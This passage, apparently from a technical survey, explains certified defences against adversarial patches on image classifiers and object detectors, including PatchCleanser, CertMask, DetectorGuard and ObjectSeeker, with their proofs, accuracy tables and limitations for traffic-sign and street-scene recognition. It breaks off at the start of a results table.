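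Now suppose the sign carries a patch that covers columns 40 to 71 and rows 110 to 141 and makes the classifier return "speed limit". Only one mask, over columns 33 to 96 and rows 99 to 162, hides the whole patch. The first round might produce "speed limit" 34 times, "stop" once from that mask, and "yield" once from a neighbouring mask that covers a strip of the patch. "Yield" fails in the second round, because one of the added masks hides the whole patch and the label changes to "stop". The mask that gave "stop" already hides the patch, so the 36 second masks only cover more of the clean picture, and the label stays "stop" every time. The defence returns "stop" after at most 108 runs, even though 34 of the 36 first-round runs gave "speed limit".

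### Why no patch can change the result

The certificate requires that the classifier return the correct label for the clean image under every pair of masks. Let $F$ be the classifier, $x$ the clean image, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal{M}$ the set of masks. The condition, which the paper calls *two-mask correctness*, is

$$F(x \odot m_0 \odot m_1) = y \quad \text{for all } m_0, m_1 \in \mathcal{M}$$

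The two masks may be the same one, so the condition also covers each mask used alone. With 36 masks, there are 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 pairs of different masks and 36 masks used alone, which makes 666 pictures to classify.

Let $x'$ be the image $x$ with any patch from the threat model, and let $m^*$ be a mask that hides this patch. Then $x' \odot m^* = x \odot m^*$, and the equality still holds when another mask is applied to both sides. The defence can return a label in three ways, and the label is correct in each.

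- All first-round labels agree. One of them comes from $m^*$, and $F(x \odot m^*) = y$, so the common label is $y$.
- A dissenting mask $m$ passes the second round. One of the 36 second masks is $m^*$, and the label for that copy is $F(x \odot m \odot m^*) = y$. Since all 36 labels agree, the defence returns $y$.
- No dissenter passes, and the defence returns the majority label. If that label were wrong, $m^*$ would be a dissenter, because its label is $y$. Every second-round label for $m^*$ is also $y$ by the condition, so $m^*$ would have passed, which is a contradiction.

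The proof shows that testing the classifier on 666 masked copies of a clean image is enough to cover infinitely many possible patches. If every label is correct, the image is certified as robust. If any label is wrong, the image can't be certified, even if no attack would work.

Like certified recall, the test needs a clean, labelled image, so it can't certify a picture taken on the road. *MRCert* (2026) claims to be the first masking defence that certifies the recovered label of an already patched image after deployment.

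### Accuracy and computing time

PatchCleanser greatly reduced the accuracy lost to certification. With a vision transformer, a type of network that compares blocks of the image with one another, its clean accuracy on ImageNet was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the same network without a defence. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the image was 62.1%, which was higher than PatchGuard's clean accuracy.

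The gain required more computing time, which Xiang and colleagues measured on a single graphics card. The PatchCleanser accuracies in this table come from a random sample of 5,000 ImageNet images, so they differ slightly from the full results.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, 2% patch | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, no defence | 84.8% | none | 16.7 ms |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% | 44.2 ms |
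| PatchCleanser, 4 masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 78.8 ms |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.8% | 62.2% | 672.4 ms |

With only four masks, each has to be 128 pixels wide and hides a third of the picture. Clean accuracy barely drops, but many more images fail the test with two masks.

PatchCleanser's accuracy under actual attacks was higher than its certified accuracy. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the researchers trained patches against the undefended transformer and then applied PatchCleanser. It classified 77.2% of the images correctly when the attacker tried one patch location, and 69.9% when the attacker tried ten and spent more steps on each. The certified accuracy was 63.6% in both cases. These attacks didn't target PatchCleanser, so an attacker who knew about the defence might bring its accuracy closer to the certified figure.

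Computing takes longest when an attacker causes many dissenting labels. A program that stores its results never needs more than 666 different masked copies, but that number grows with the square of the number of masks. The paper's appendix describes a variant called challenger masking that avoids this growth. It takes two masks with different labels, applies both at once, and eliminates the mask whose label doesn't match the result. Under the two-mask condition, the mask that hides the patch is never eliminated, so the certificate is the same. With 36 masks, the variant needs at most 71 runs. Its clean accuracy is slightly lower because a wrong dissenting label has to pass fewer tests.

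### CertMask's claim to need one round

Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) claim in *CertMask* to certify more images than PatchCleanser, using a single round of masks and computation that grows only linearly with the number of masks. Their method covers every possible patch with several masks.

A mask of width $M$ hides a patch of width $p$ completely if the centre of the patch lies in a central strip of the mask that is $M - p$ wide. Placing these strips side by side covers an axis of length $L$ with $\lceil L/(M-p) \rceil$ masks. To hide each patch position $k = a \cdot b$ times, CertMask places the masks $a$ times as densely along one axis and $b$ times as densely along the other. For a square image, this takes

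$$N = \left\lceil \frac{aL}{M - p} \right\rceil \cdot \left\lceil \frac{bL}{M - p} \right\rceil$$

masks, and those that run over one edge continue at the opposite edge. If all the predictions agree, CertMask returns their label. If they disagree and one label appears exactly $k$ times, it returns that label, on the reasoning that the $k$ masks that hide the patch produced it. In every other case it returns the majority label.

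On ImageNet with a 2% patch, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy for the vision transformer. That certified accuracy is 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. With a ResNet, the reported gain is 16.8 points, from 53.0% to 69.8%. Smaller masks could explain part of these gains. Each CertMask mask is 48 pixels wide and hides under 5% of the picture, whereas PatchCleanser certifies an image only if the classifier labels it correctly with up to 16% hidden.

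But the published proofs don't establish that these images are safe. The paper's four theorems concern when a mask covers a patch and how many masks are enough, not whether the decision rule returns the correct label. In the ImageNet setting, neighbouring masks are only 5 to 8 pixels apart, and six of them hide any given patch. If a seventh leaves only a thin strip of the patch exposed, the classifier might return "stop" for that copy too. "Stop" would then appear seven times instead of six, and the rule would fall back on the majority label, which is the attacker's. The attacker could also cause a second false label to appear exactly six times. The same ambiguity limits Minority Reports to an alarm, and PatchCleanser needs its second mask to resolve it.

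Some of the reported results are also puzzling. One version of CertMask repeats the same masks six times, which can't add information because a fixed classifier gives the same answer each time. Its ImageNet accuracies, 82.0% clean and 78.6% certified against a 3% patch, are identical to those with single coverage. The paper also reports about 62% certified accuracy with masks 120 pixels wide, but 66.8% against a patch 130 pixels wide, which would need even larger masks. Until someone proves the decision rule correct, the 75.5% shouldn't be treated as a guarantee comparable to PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

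CertMask's claim about computation needs a similar qualification. For $L = 224$, $M = 48$, $p = 32$ and $k = 3 \times 2$, the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. PatchCleanser usually needs 36 runs for a clean image and never more than 666 different ones. CertMask's number of runs grows linearly with the number of masks, but it uses about 33 times as many masks as PatchCleanser. At 16.7 milliseconds per run, processing the 1,176 masked copies one at a time would take about 20 seconds. The paper gives no running times, and challenger masking had already achieved linear growth, with a proof.

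### The conditions of the proof

Two-mask correctness depends on how well the classifier recognises pictures with parts missing. PatchCleanser improved this with Cutout, which blanks out random squares in the training images. Cutout raised a ResNet's certified accuracy from 41.6% to 53.0% on ImageNet and from 0.9% to 65.3% on photographs of house numbers. In McCoyd and colleagues' experiments, too, the defence was extremely ineffective without such training.

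PatchCleanser also depends on training with masked images when it is used on traffic signs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied it to two normally trained sign classifiers and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of the test images. Training with masked images raised this to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered the defended models' accuracy on unpatched images by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Without that training, PatchCleanser was slightly worse than no defence. When images were actually attacked, one model was right 72.8% of the time with it and 76.1% without it. The patches in that test were digital and designed to fool the undefended model. The certified figures don't depend on the attack, but they come from 2,000 of the 12,630 test images and a single training run per setting.

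Training can't help when the masks hide the entire object. On ImageNet, certified accuracy tended to be lower for images with smaller objects, and it ranged from 4% to 100% across classes. A single 64-pixel mask may hide a sign 40 pixels wide in a street scene, while a sign that fills the frame may remain recognisable under two.

The proof also depends on the assumed patch size, since a larger patch may stick out from under every mask. Overestimating the size is safer but requires larger masks. With 36 masks, certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide. A long thin strip can also escape masks designed for a square of the same area. PatchCleanser can cover every rectangle of up to 1% of the image by combining masks for six shapes, but on 500 test images this reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Its certified accuracy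 was 45.8% against two separate 1% patches, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch.

CertMask makes the same assumption about size. In the extended version of their paper, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) allow a patch of any shape that fits within the assumed width and height. They allow several patches only if one mask can cover them all. ObjectSeeker, a defence for object detectors, uses masks that don't require an estimate of the patch's size.

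Finally, the proof assumes one correct label for the whole image, which makes it clear what "all copies agree" means. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser's double masking to images with several labels, but those labels still don't give the objects' locations. In a street scene, one mask may hide a cyclist while another hides a parked car, so a detector's output should differ between the two copies even without an attack. One way to reuse these methods inside a detector is to run a robust classifier on small sections of the scene, but the defence then needs a new rule for combining the results.

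## Why a detector is harder to protect, and a first provable defence

PatchCleanser's vote relies on each image having one correct label. A detector's correct output for a street scene is a list of boxes, and the defender doesn't know in advance how long that list should be.

### Where the vote fails

Suppose a 416-by-416-pixel image shows a pedestrian 30 pixels wide and 80 high, a parked car 150 wide and 70 high, and a distant cyclist 25 wide and 40 high. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels and six masks per axis, PatchCleanser's formula gives masks of 96 by 96 pixels. One of the 36 masks may hide the whole pedestrian, and another may hide the whole cyclist. The detector would then return three boxes for most of the masked copies and two for some, so the copies would disagree even though nobody has attacked the image.

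The second round can't settle the disagreement. PatchCleanser accepts a dissenting mask's list only if the list stays the same when it adds each of the 36 masks in turn. In this scene, at least one added mask always hides the pedestrian or the cyclist and changes the list, so no dissenting mask passes and PatchCleanser returns the most frequent list. That list is correct for the clean image. But if a patch on the road makes the detector miss the pedestrian, only the copies whose mask covers the patch still include a box for the pedestrian, perhaps one copy in 36. PatchCleanser then returns the most frequent list, which contains only the car and the cyclist.

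The proof fails for the same reason. Two-mask correctness requires the same result under every pair of masks, which is impossible when an object fits under one mask. Xiang and Mittal found that such small objects are common in PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs with 20 labelled classes, and in COCO, which has 80. In images of 416 by 416 pixels, more than 36% of VOC objects and 66% of COCO objects are smaller than a 64 by 64 pixel square. 15.2% of VOC objects and 44.5% of COCO objects have a smaller area than the patch, a 32 by 32 pixel square. If an attacker can place the patch directly over one of these, there may be nothing left to detect.

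A separate vote on each object would avoid comparing whole lists, but the defence would have to know which boxes in different copies belong to the same object. Suppose one mask covers the left 56 columns of the parked car and another covers the right 60. If the detector draws its boxes around the visible parts, the two boxes share 34 of the car's 150 columns, so their IoU is only 0.23. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, they would count as two cars. A much lower cut-off would join them, but it might also merge two pedestrians walking side by side. The class can also change between copies because, according to Xiang and colleagues, detectors confuse similar classes, such as cars and buses, when a mask hides part of the object.

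Counting votes across the masked copies is also unreliable. If a pedestrian is detected in only one of 36 copies, the patch may be hiding a real person in the other 35, or the detector may have mistaken a lamp post partly covered by a mask for a person. A detector therefore needs a rule that can accept an object found in only a few copies without accepting every false detection.

### How a patch acts from a distance

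Checking only the area around each object would not be enough either, because detectors also use the rest of the image. Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection* by placing a patch in the top-left corner of the image. They attacked YOLOv2, using only VOC images in which no object of the targeted class touched the patch. The patch measured 100 by 100 pixels, just under 6% of the image, and they trained it to lower the targeted class's score wherever an object of that class appeared.

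With a new patch for every image, mAP fell from 76.0% to 55.4%. A white square in the same place left it at 76.3% and random noise at 76.2%, so the patch's pattern caused the drop. AP fell most for trains and aeroplanes, by about 35 and 34 points, and fell by 16 points for people. One fixed patch per class, trained on half of the images and tested on the other half, was about as effective, lowering mAP from 76.9% to 56.2%. On KITTI, a collection of street images recorded from a car, such patches reduced AP from 59.0% to 31.8% for cars and from 51.7% to 34.2% for people.

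These numbers may partly reflect objects that YOLOv2 relabelled rather than missed, because the main attack lowered only the class score. But a version that lowered objectness had a similar effect, reducing mAP to 58.5%. The patches were also digital and about ten times the area of the 32-pixel patch in the example above.

Saha and colleagues then tried to make the detector rely less on an object's surroundings. When they shrank the filters in YOLOv2's later layers to a single cell, so that its features drew on a smaller area, the corner patch had no effect on mAP, which was 59.6% with and without it. But the undefended detector had scored 76.9% on clean images, so the change lowered clean mAP by 17 points, much as small receptive fields had lowered PatchGuard's clean accuracy. A gentler method penalised the network during training whenever pixels outside an object's box influenced that object's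 score. It kept clean mAP at 76.1% and raised mAP under attack from 56.2% to 64.8%, but came with no proof of robustness.

### Certifying several labels without boxes

*PatchDEMUX* solves part of the detector's problem by splitting it into questions that each have one correct answer. For every class, it treats the network as a separate classifier that outputs only "present" or "absent", and protects each classifier with PatchCleanser. In the street scene, the "car" classifier should return "present" under every pair of masks, even if a mask hides the cyclist. The defence then combines the results into a list of classes.

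Certification also works class by class. If the classifier for a class gives the right answer for all pairs of masks, no patch can remove that class from the list when it is in the picture, or add it when it is not.

The paper improves on this by using the fact that one patch can be in only one place. Suppose an image shows a dog, a bicycle and some people, and none of the three classes passes the test. The dog and the bicycle are vulnerable to a patch at the bottom left, the people to a patch near the top. Let $\lambda_i(r)$ be 1 if class $i$ is provably safe from a patch at location $r$, and 0 otherwise. The number of uncertified classes that an attacker can suppress at once is at most

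$$\max_{r} \sum_i \bigl(1 - \lambda_i(r)\bigr)$$

At the bottom left this sum is 2, near the top it is 1, and elsewhere it is 0. So at least one of the three classes will survive any attack, and the certified recall is 1/3 instead of 0. However, this doesn't guarantee which class survives, so an attack could still hide the people and leave only the bicycle detected.

On about 41,000 COCO images, with 36 masks and a patch covering 2% of the image, the defence had a clean AP of 85.3%, against 91.1% for the undefended network. Certified AP was 41.8% with the basic test and 44.9% with the improved one. On VOC, clean AP was 92.6% and certified AP was 56.0%. These AP figures are for labels, so they can't be compared with a detector's AP for boxes. *PatchDEMUX* attributes the large gap between clean and certified AP partly to COCO's many small objects, which the masks can hide.

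The median computing time rose from 31 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds per image. Protecting only one class took 1.5 seconds. The network scores all 80 classes in a single run, so the defence can reuse each masked copy for every class. But protecting more classes makes it more likely that at least one needs the second round.

For a car, the larger problem is that the labels have no positions. If three people are standing on the pavement and a fourth is on the crossing, the label "person: present" is correct even when the patch hides the fourth. To protect that person, a defence has to test for objects at each place in the image.

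### What counts as a robust detection

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but a detector under attack may return a box that is too small, too large or out of place. Researchers have to decide which of these boxes still count as correct detections.

The most lenient definition accepts an alarm in place of a box. A stricter one requires a box that overlaps the object, however slightly. Others set a minimum for the overlap, which Xiang and colleagues measure by intersection over area (IoA). For the true box $b$ and a reported box $b'$,

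$$\mathrm{IoA}(b, b') = \frac{|b \cap b'|}{|b|}$$

where $|b|$ is the area of the box and $b \cap b'$ is the region that the two boxes share. IoA is therefore the share of the true box that the reported box covers. In their definition, it is 0 if the class labels differ. The most demanding option is to require a high IoU, as benchmarks do for clean images.

The table applies these measures to a pedestrian whose true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, assuming that the label is correct.

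| Reported box | IoA | IoU | Any overlap | IoA above 0.5 | IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 20, on the head | 0.20 | 0.20 | yes | no | no |
| 160 × 200, around the whole person | 1.00 | 0.125 | yes | yes | no |
| 40 × 100, moved 10 pixels sideways | 0.75 | 0.60 | yes | yes | yes |

The large box has a perfect IoA of 1 because it covers the whole pedestrian, but seven eighths of it is background. A box around the entire image would have the same IoA for every object of its class. IoU's denominator also includes the excess area, so IoU can never exceed IoA.

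Requiring a high IoU under attack would count some accurate detections as failures. If a patch covers the lower 60% of the pedestrian, a box drawn exactly around the visible part has an IoU of only 0.4. Xiang and Mittal argue that detecting part of a pedestrian or a car is enough for a self-driving car to make the right decision. That is plausible for the decision to brake, but less so for the decisions that follow. A car that estimates distance from the height or lower edge of a box may misjudge the distance when the box covers only the head, and a tracker that matches boxes by overlap may fail to link the small box to the earlier full-size one.

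DetectorGuard uses the most lenient standard. To count as protected, an object must have a correct box in the clean image. Under attack, the defence must either return a box that covers part of the object or raise an alarm.

### DetectorGuard's map of objects

Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard builds on robust classifiers, which in 2021 were far ahead of any defence for detectors. It leaves the boxes to an ordinary detector and uses the robust classifier only to check for boxes the detector missed. Running the classifier at every position and reporting everything it found would produce too many false detections. If it mistook background for an object at only 1% of 1,681 positions, it would report objects at about 17 positions per image where there were none.

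The ordinary detector, called the base detector, processes the image as usual. Alongside it, DetectorGuard runs BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 whose features each draw on just 33 by 33 pixels. For an image of 416 by 416 pixels, BagNet produces a grid of 48 by 48 features spaced 8 pixels apart. By PatchGuard's formula, a 32-pixel patch can corrupt at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{32 + 33 - 1}{8} \right\rceil = 8$$

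features along each axis, or 64 of the 2,304.

Each feature supplies a score for every object class and for "background". DetectorGuard sets negative scores to zero and slides a window of 8 by 8 features across the grid, which gives 41 × 41 = 1,681 positions. At each position, it adds up the scores for each class inside the window. Since the network computes the features only once, the overlapping windows add little computing time.

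DetectorGuard then combines these totals into an objectness map, a grid that marks where an object probably is but not what it is. It adds each window's totals to all 64 grid cells that the window covers, so a cell away from the edges receives totals from 64 windows. For each cell, it takes the highest sum for any object class, discards the class label, and marks the cell as occupied if the sum exceeds a threshold. For VOC, the threshold corresponds to an average of 32 per window.

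Finally, DetectorGuard compares the map with the detector's boxes. It erases the marks inside every box, because the detector has already accounted for them. A clustering program then searches the remaining marks for dense groups. A mark is the core of a cluster if at least 24 marks lie within three cells of it, and the program ignores scattered marks. If the program finds a cluster, DetectorGuard raises an alarm and returns no boxes. Otherwise it returns the base detector's output unchanged.

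In the street scene, the detector might find the pedestrian, the car and the cyclist, while the map has marks for only the pedestrian and the car. The boxes erase both groups of marks, and DetectorGuard returns all three boxes. If a patch makes the detector miss the pedestrian, the marks on that person remain and set off the alarm. But if it makes the detector miss the cyclist, no marks remain to set off the alarm.

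### Why a weak classifier hardly affects clean images

Two of the three kinds of mistake that robust classifiers make on clean images do no harm in DetectorGuard. Confusing two object classes, such as bicycles and motorbikes, doesn't affect the map because it contains no class names. If a classifier mistakes an object for background, DetectorGuard still keeps the detector's box, even if the map is empty there.

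On a clean image, the classifier can spoil the result only by mistaking background for an object, which can cause a false alarm. The threshold removes weak marks and the clustering step removes isolated ones, so only a dense group of strong false marks triggers the alarm. Raising the threshold can make such groups rare, but the classifier then overlooks more real objects. These misses don't affect clean performance, but they reduce the number of objects that the defence can protect.

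Xiang and Mittal describe this as provable robustness "for free". That is accurate for clean AP, but the price appears in certified recall.

### Why a certified object can't disappear unnoticed

The guarantee depends on how far an attacker can lower the marks on an object. Setting negative scores to zero provides the limit. For each possible patch position, the test identifies the features that the patch can reach. The most damaging thing an attacker can do to a class is to reduce all its scores at those features to zero. Let $W$ be the features in a window, $P$ those that the patch can reach, and $v_{i,c}$ the score of feature $i$ for class $c$ on the clean image. Whatever the patch looks like, the window's total for that class is at least

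$$\sum_{i \in W \setminus P} \max(0, v_{i,c})$$

Suppose the windows over one cell have an average "person" total of 50 on the clean image, and the features within reach of the patch contribute 12 of that. An attacker can lower the average no further than 38, still above the threshold of 32, so the cell stays marked. If those features contribute 25 instead, the average could fall to 25, which is below the threshold, so the test must count the mark as lost.

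Repeating this for every cell gives a worst-case map for that patch position. The object passes if the clustering program still finds a cluster inside its true box. The test repeats this for every position the threat model allows. It certifies the object if it passes each time and DetectorGuard detects it correctly on the clean image.

In any real attack on a certified object, the actual map contains every mark in the worst-case map and possibly more. Additional marks can't break up a cluster, so the object's cluster is still there when DetectorGuard starts comparing the map with the boxes. If no box overlaps the object, nothing erases the cluster, and the alarm goes off. The attacker can prevent the alarm only if a box covers enough of the cluster to erase it, but that box then overlaps the object. Both outcomes meet DetectorGuard's definition of success.

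The argument makes no assumption about the base detector, which the attacker may control completely.

### What DetectorGuard certified

Xiang and Mittal tested the defence with YOLOv4, Faster R-CNN, and an imaginary detector that makes no mistakes on clean images. They certified objects in a sample of 500 images per dataset against a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, or 0.6% of the image. They set the confidence thresholds to give a clean recall of 80% on VOC and 60% on COCO. They counted a patch as close if it was fewer than eight grid cells (roughly 64 pixels) from the object, and as far otherwise.

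| Dataset and detector | Clean AP, undefended | Clean AP, defended | Clean images with a false alarm | Certified recall, far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOv4 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 4.0% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| VOC, Faster R-CNN | 90.0% | 89.6% | 2.9% | 25.7% | 19.4% | 8.0% |
| VOC, perfect detector | 100% | 99.3% | 0.9% | 28.6% | 20.7% | 8.3% |
| COCO, YOLOv4 | 73.6% | 73.4% | 1.6% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
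| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 66.7% | 66.5% | 0.9% | 10.7% | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| COCO, perfect detector | 100% | 99.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |

The defence lowers clean AP by at most one point in every row. On VOC, YOLOv4 takes 54.0 milliseconds per image and the objectness map takes 48.5, so running both on one graphics card roughly doubles the time per image, but running them on separate cards barely changes it.

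The certified recall is much less impressive. A pedestrian who wears the patch is an over-patch case, and in such cases DetectorGuard with YOLOv4 certifies about one object in 13 on VOC and one in 53 on COCO. The test is strict, since one vulnerable patch position is enough for an object to fail. Certified recall is considerably higher for large objects. For dogs, which tend to fill much of a VOC photograph, it was about 60% against a close-patch.

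Most of the shortfall comes from the robust classifier. Replacing YOLOv4 with a perfect detector raises certified recall on VOC by only four points for a far-patch and by less than one for an over-patch. With a perfect detector, shrinking the patch to 8 by 8 pixels, a sixteenth of the original area, raises certified recall by only 2.0 points for a close-patch and 2.8 for an over-patch. Many objects produce too few marks on the map, with or without a patch.

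DetectorGuard's default version limits the attacker by clipping negative scores to zero, without masking anything. Xiang and Mittal also built a version with PatchGuard's masking, which deletes the strongest group of features for each class. With a perfect detector on VOC, the masking version certified 26.2% of objects against a far-patch, 17.2% against a close-patch and 4.7% against an over-patch, compared with 28.6%, 20.7% and 8.3% for clipping. Masking does worse because the patch and the defence's own mask can both remove evidence of a real object. The two versions performed similarly on clean images, which supports the claim that the design works with different robust classifiers.

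Clipping can in principle also defend against several patches. In a trial on 50 VOC images and a sixteenth of the possible combinations of positions, replacing the single patch with two patches of 24 by 24 pixels, whose combined area was only slightly larger, reduced over-patch certified recall from 8.7% to 3.1%. Far-patch recall stayed at 27.3%. Splitting a patch in two therefore helps an attacker who can place patches on the object, but not one who must keep them well away from it.

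### An alarm without a box

When DetectorGuard raises an alarm, it doesn't locate the missing object, and it withholds the detector's other boxes. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control back to its driver, and they name recovery without an alarm as a goal for future work. An attacker could also trigger the alarm deliberately, because clipping stops a patch from pushing scores below zero but sets no upper limit. A patch on a wall could therefore create strong marks and set off the alarm whenever the patch is in view.

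The guarantee doesn't cover labels, which makes it weaker than it might seem. Suppose a pedestrian stands in front of a parked car. The car's box covers the pedestrian too, so it erases the pedestrian's marks. If a patch now hides the pedestrian from the detector, DetectorGuard raises no alarm and returns only the car. Under its definition the pedestrian still counts as detected, because a box overlaps them. The planner would keep clear of the parked car but wouldn't account for a pedestrian who might step into the road.

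DetectorGuard also lets phantom objects through, because it accepts every box from the base detector, even those with no marks beneath them. It does this because on clean images such boxes usually belong to real objects that the classifier missed. Xiang and Mittal propose running a second robust classifier on each box and dropping those it labels "background", but they offer no proof for this extension and report no tests of it.

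Lowering the threshold for marks certifies more objects but causes more false alarms. A better robust classifier would also certify more. ObjectSeeker, by Xiang and colleagues, instead drops the small receptive fields and runs an ordinary detector on masked copies of the image. It returns boxes instead of alarms and certified roughly two to six times as many objects.

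## Detecting objects on half-masked images

ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, runs an ordinary detector on many masked copies of an image and combines the resulting boxes. A cyclist detected in only one copy can still appear in the final list, so masks that hide the cyclist in other copies do no harm. For this to work, some masks must remove the patch even though its size is unknown, and the defence must discard the many duplicate boxes without letting an attacker exploit that step.

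### Blanking one side of a line

ObjectSeeker draws $k$ vertical and $k$ horizontal lines, evenly spaced, across the image. For each vertical line, it makes one copy of the image with everything to the left blanked out and another with everything to the right blanked out. It does the same above and below each horizontal line. This gives $4k$ masked images. The detector runs on all of them and the original, which makes 121 runs at the default $k = 30$.

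In an image of 620 by 620 pixels, the lines are 20 pixels apart, at 20, 40 and so on up to 600. Suppose a patch covers columns 300 to 362 and rows 320 to 382, counted from the top left, which is 1% of the image. Keeping only the columns left of line 300 removes the whole patch, and so does keeping only those right of line 380. Keeping only the rows above line 320, or only those below line 400, also works. Lines further from the patch work too, if the side without the patch is kept. In total, 54 of the 120 masked images contain no trace of the patch.

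A PatchCleanser mask has to be at least as wide as the patch, but ObjectSeeker's masks can be chosen without knowing the patch's size, because each one covers everything from a line to the edge of the image. If the patch were a banner from column 100 to column 500, some of the same 120 ObjectSeeker masks would still remove it, such as the one that keeps the rows above line 320.

Only the width and height of the patch's shape matter, so a circle counts the same as the square around it. This works well for compact patches but badly for some others, such as a thin frame around a pedestrian. The frame covers few pixels, but any half-image that leaves out all of it also leaves out the pedestrian.

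Masks this large remove much of the scene, so the defence depends on how much of the object remains visible in the best patch-free copy. In an image of this size, a far-patch lies more than 62 pixels from the object, so at least three lines fall in the gap and at least one copy shows the whole object without the patch. The gap beside a close-patch may be too narrow to contain a line, and the best copy can then cut off a strip of the object almost 20 pixels wide. Losing that strip matters little for a bus but could remove most of a distant cyclist. With an over-patch, every copy that removes the patch also removes part of the object.

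### Merging the boxes

If ObjectSeeker returned every box from all 121 runs, it would find most objects but report each one dozens of times. When Xiang and colleagues tried this, precision was very low. The defence therefore treats boxes found on the original image (base boxes) differently from those found on the masked images (masked boxes).

A masked box needs a higher confidence score than a base box to count as a detection. For YOLOR, a single-pass detector, on the VOC photographs, when the threshold for base boxes is 0.5, the threshold for masked boxes is 0.9. The higher threshold filters out many weak false detections, such as a half-hidden lamp post that looks a little like a person.

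ObjectSeeker then removes duplicates of the base boxes. It drops a masked box $b$ if a base box $b^*$ with the same class label covers more than a share $\tau$ of it:

$$\mathrm{IoA}(b, b^*) > \tau$$

The default for $\tau$ is 0.6. IoA works better here than IoU because many masked boxes surround only part of an object. A box around the upper 40% of a pedestrian has an IoA of 1 with the full box, but an IoU of only 0.4.

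On a clean image, the base boxes usually cover the masked boxes, so the filter removes nearly all duplicates and the output is almost the same as the detector's own. But if the detector labels a half-masked car "bus", for example, the filter keeps that box as a false positive because its label doesn't match the "car" base box.

In the last step, ObjectSeeker groups the remaining masked boxes. Two boxes of the same class are neighbours if one covers more than 90% of the other, and chains of neighbours form a cluster. The defence replaces each cluster with the union of its boxes and adds these unions to the base boxes.

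Suppose the patch in the example sits on a pedestrian who occupies columns 280 to 400 and rows 200 to 500, and the detector misses this person whenever the patch is visible. The original image then gives no base box for the pedestrian. The copies that keep the rows above lines 320, 300 and 280 still show the head and upper body without the patch. If the detector recognises a person in each copy, it draws three nested boxes. No base box removes them, so ObjectSeeker groups them into a cluster and returns a box around rows 200 to 320.

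The detector may also recognise the legs in the copy that keeps the rows below line 400. The box around the legs doesn't overlap the upper one, so ObjectSeeker would return two boxes for one pedestrian. That is much safer than returning none, but the tracker would have to assign both to the same person.

### Why an attacker can't remove the object

The certificate starts from a masked box $b$ that the detector finds on a patch-free copy. Since the mask removes every pixel the attacker controls, the detector finds the same box whatever is printed on the patch. But the attacker may control all the base boxes and every masked box from copies where the patch is still visible. The proof must show that no combination of these attacker-controlled boxes can leave the object without a box.

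Let $g$ be the true box, $|b|$ the area of $b$, and $|b \setminus g|$ the area of the part of $b$ that lies outside $g$. The only step that can remove $b$ is the filter, which requires a base box $b^*$ that covers more than $\tau|b|$ of it. At most $|b \setminus g|$ of that overlap can lie outside the object, so the rest must lie inside:

$$|g \cap b^*| \ge |b \cap b^*| - |b \setminus g| > \tau|b| - |b \setminus g|$$

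Dividing by the object's area gives

$$\mathrm{IoA}(g, b^*) > \frac{\tau|b| - |b \setminus g|}{|g|}$$

ObjectSeeker never deletes a base box, so $b^*$ is in the output and covers at least this share of the object. The attacker can remove the masked box only by supplying another box in the same place with the same label.

If no base box removes $b$, then $b$ goes on to the clustering step. It covers an area $|b| - |b \setminus g|$ of the object, which is at least as much as the bound requires. Clustering discards nothing, because every box belongs to a cluster, even if it is the only member. The attacker can add false boxes to the cluster, but the union of its boxes can only grow, so it still covers everything that $b$ covered.

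In the example, the object's area is 120 × 300 = 36,000 pixels. A box drawn exactly around the part above row 320 has an area of 120 × 120 = 14,400 pixels and lies entirely inside the object. With $\tau = 0.6$, the bound is

$$\frac{14{,}400 \times 0.6 - 0}{36{,}000} = 0.24$$

If an attacker only hides the pedestrian, this box remains and covers 40% of the person. To reduce the coverage towards 24%, the attacker must create a false "person" box that covers just over 60% of the masked box and no other part of the pedestrian. A less accurate masked box gives a weaker guarantee. If it extends 10 pixels too far on both the left and right, the bound falls to 21%.

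The certificate must hold for every patch position in the threat model. If the patch moves up by one pixel, line 320 cuts through it, and that copy no longer removes all of it. The best remaining copies keep the rows above line 300 or below line 400. Each shows a third of the pedestrian, and the bound falls to 0.20. The test must cover 312,481 positions for this patch size, but it needs no extra detector runs because the patch-free copies all come from the same 120 masked versions of the clean image.

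ObjectSeeker certifies the object if, for every position, at least one masked box has a bound above a chosen threshold $T$. The main results use $T = 0$, so a masked box passes if more than 40% of it lies inside the true box. A base box must cover more than 60% of the masked box to remove it. Together these shares exceed 100%, so any base box that removes the masked box must overlap the true box.

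### Certified recall on VOC and COCO

Xiang and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker on about 5,000 images each from VOC and COCO. They used two ordinary detectors, YOLOR and a Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer, without retraining either for the defence. The attacker had one square patch covering 1% of the image. As in the DetectorGuard experiments, they set the confidence thresholds to give a clean recall of 80% on VOC and 60% on COCO. They also reran DetectorGuard with the same two detectors.

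Unlike DetectorGuard, ObjectSeeker can guarantee the class label as well as the box. For a fair comparison, the researchers also tested a version of ObjectSeeker that ignores labels when it merges boxes.

| Dataset and detector (undefended AP) | Defence | Clean AP | Far-patch | Close-patch | Over-patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
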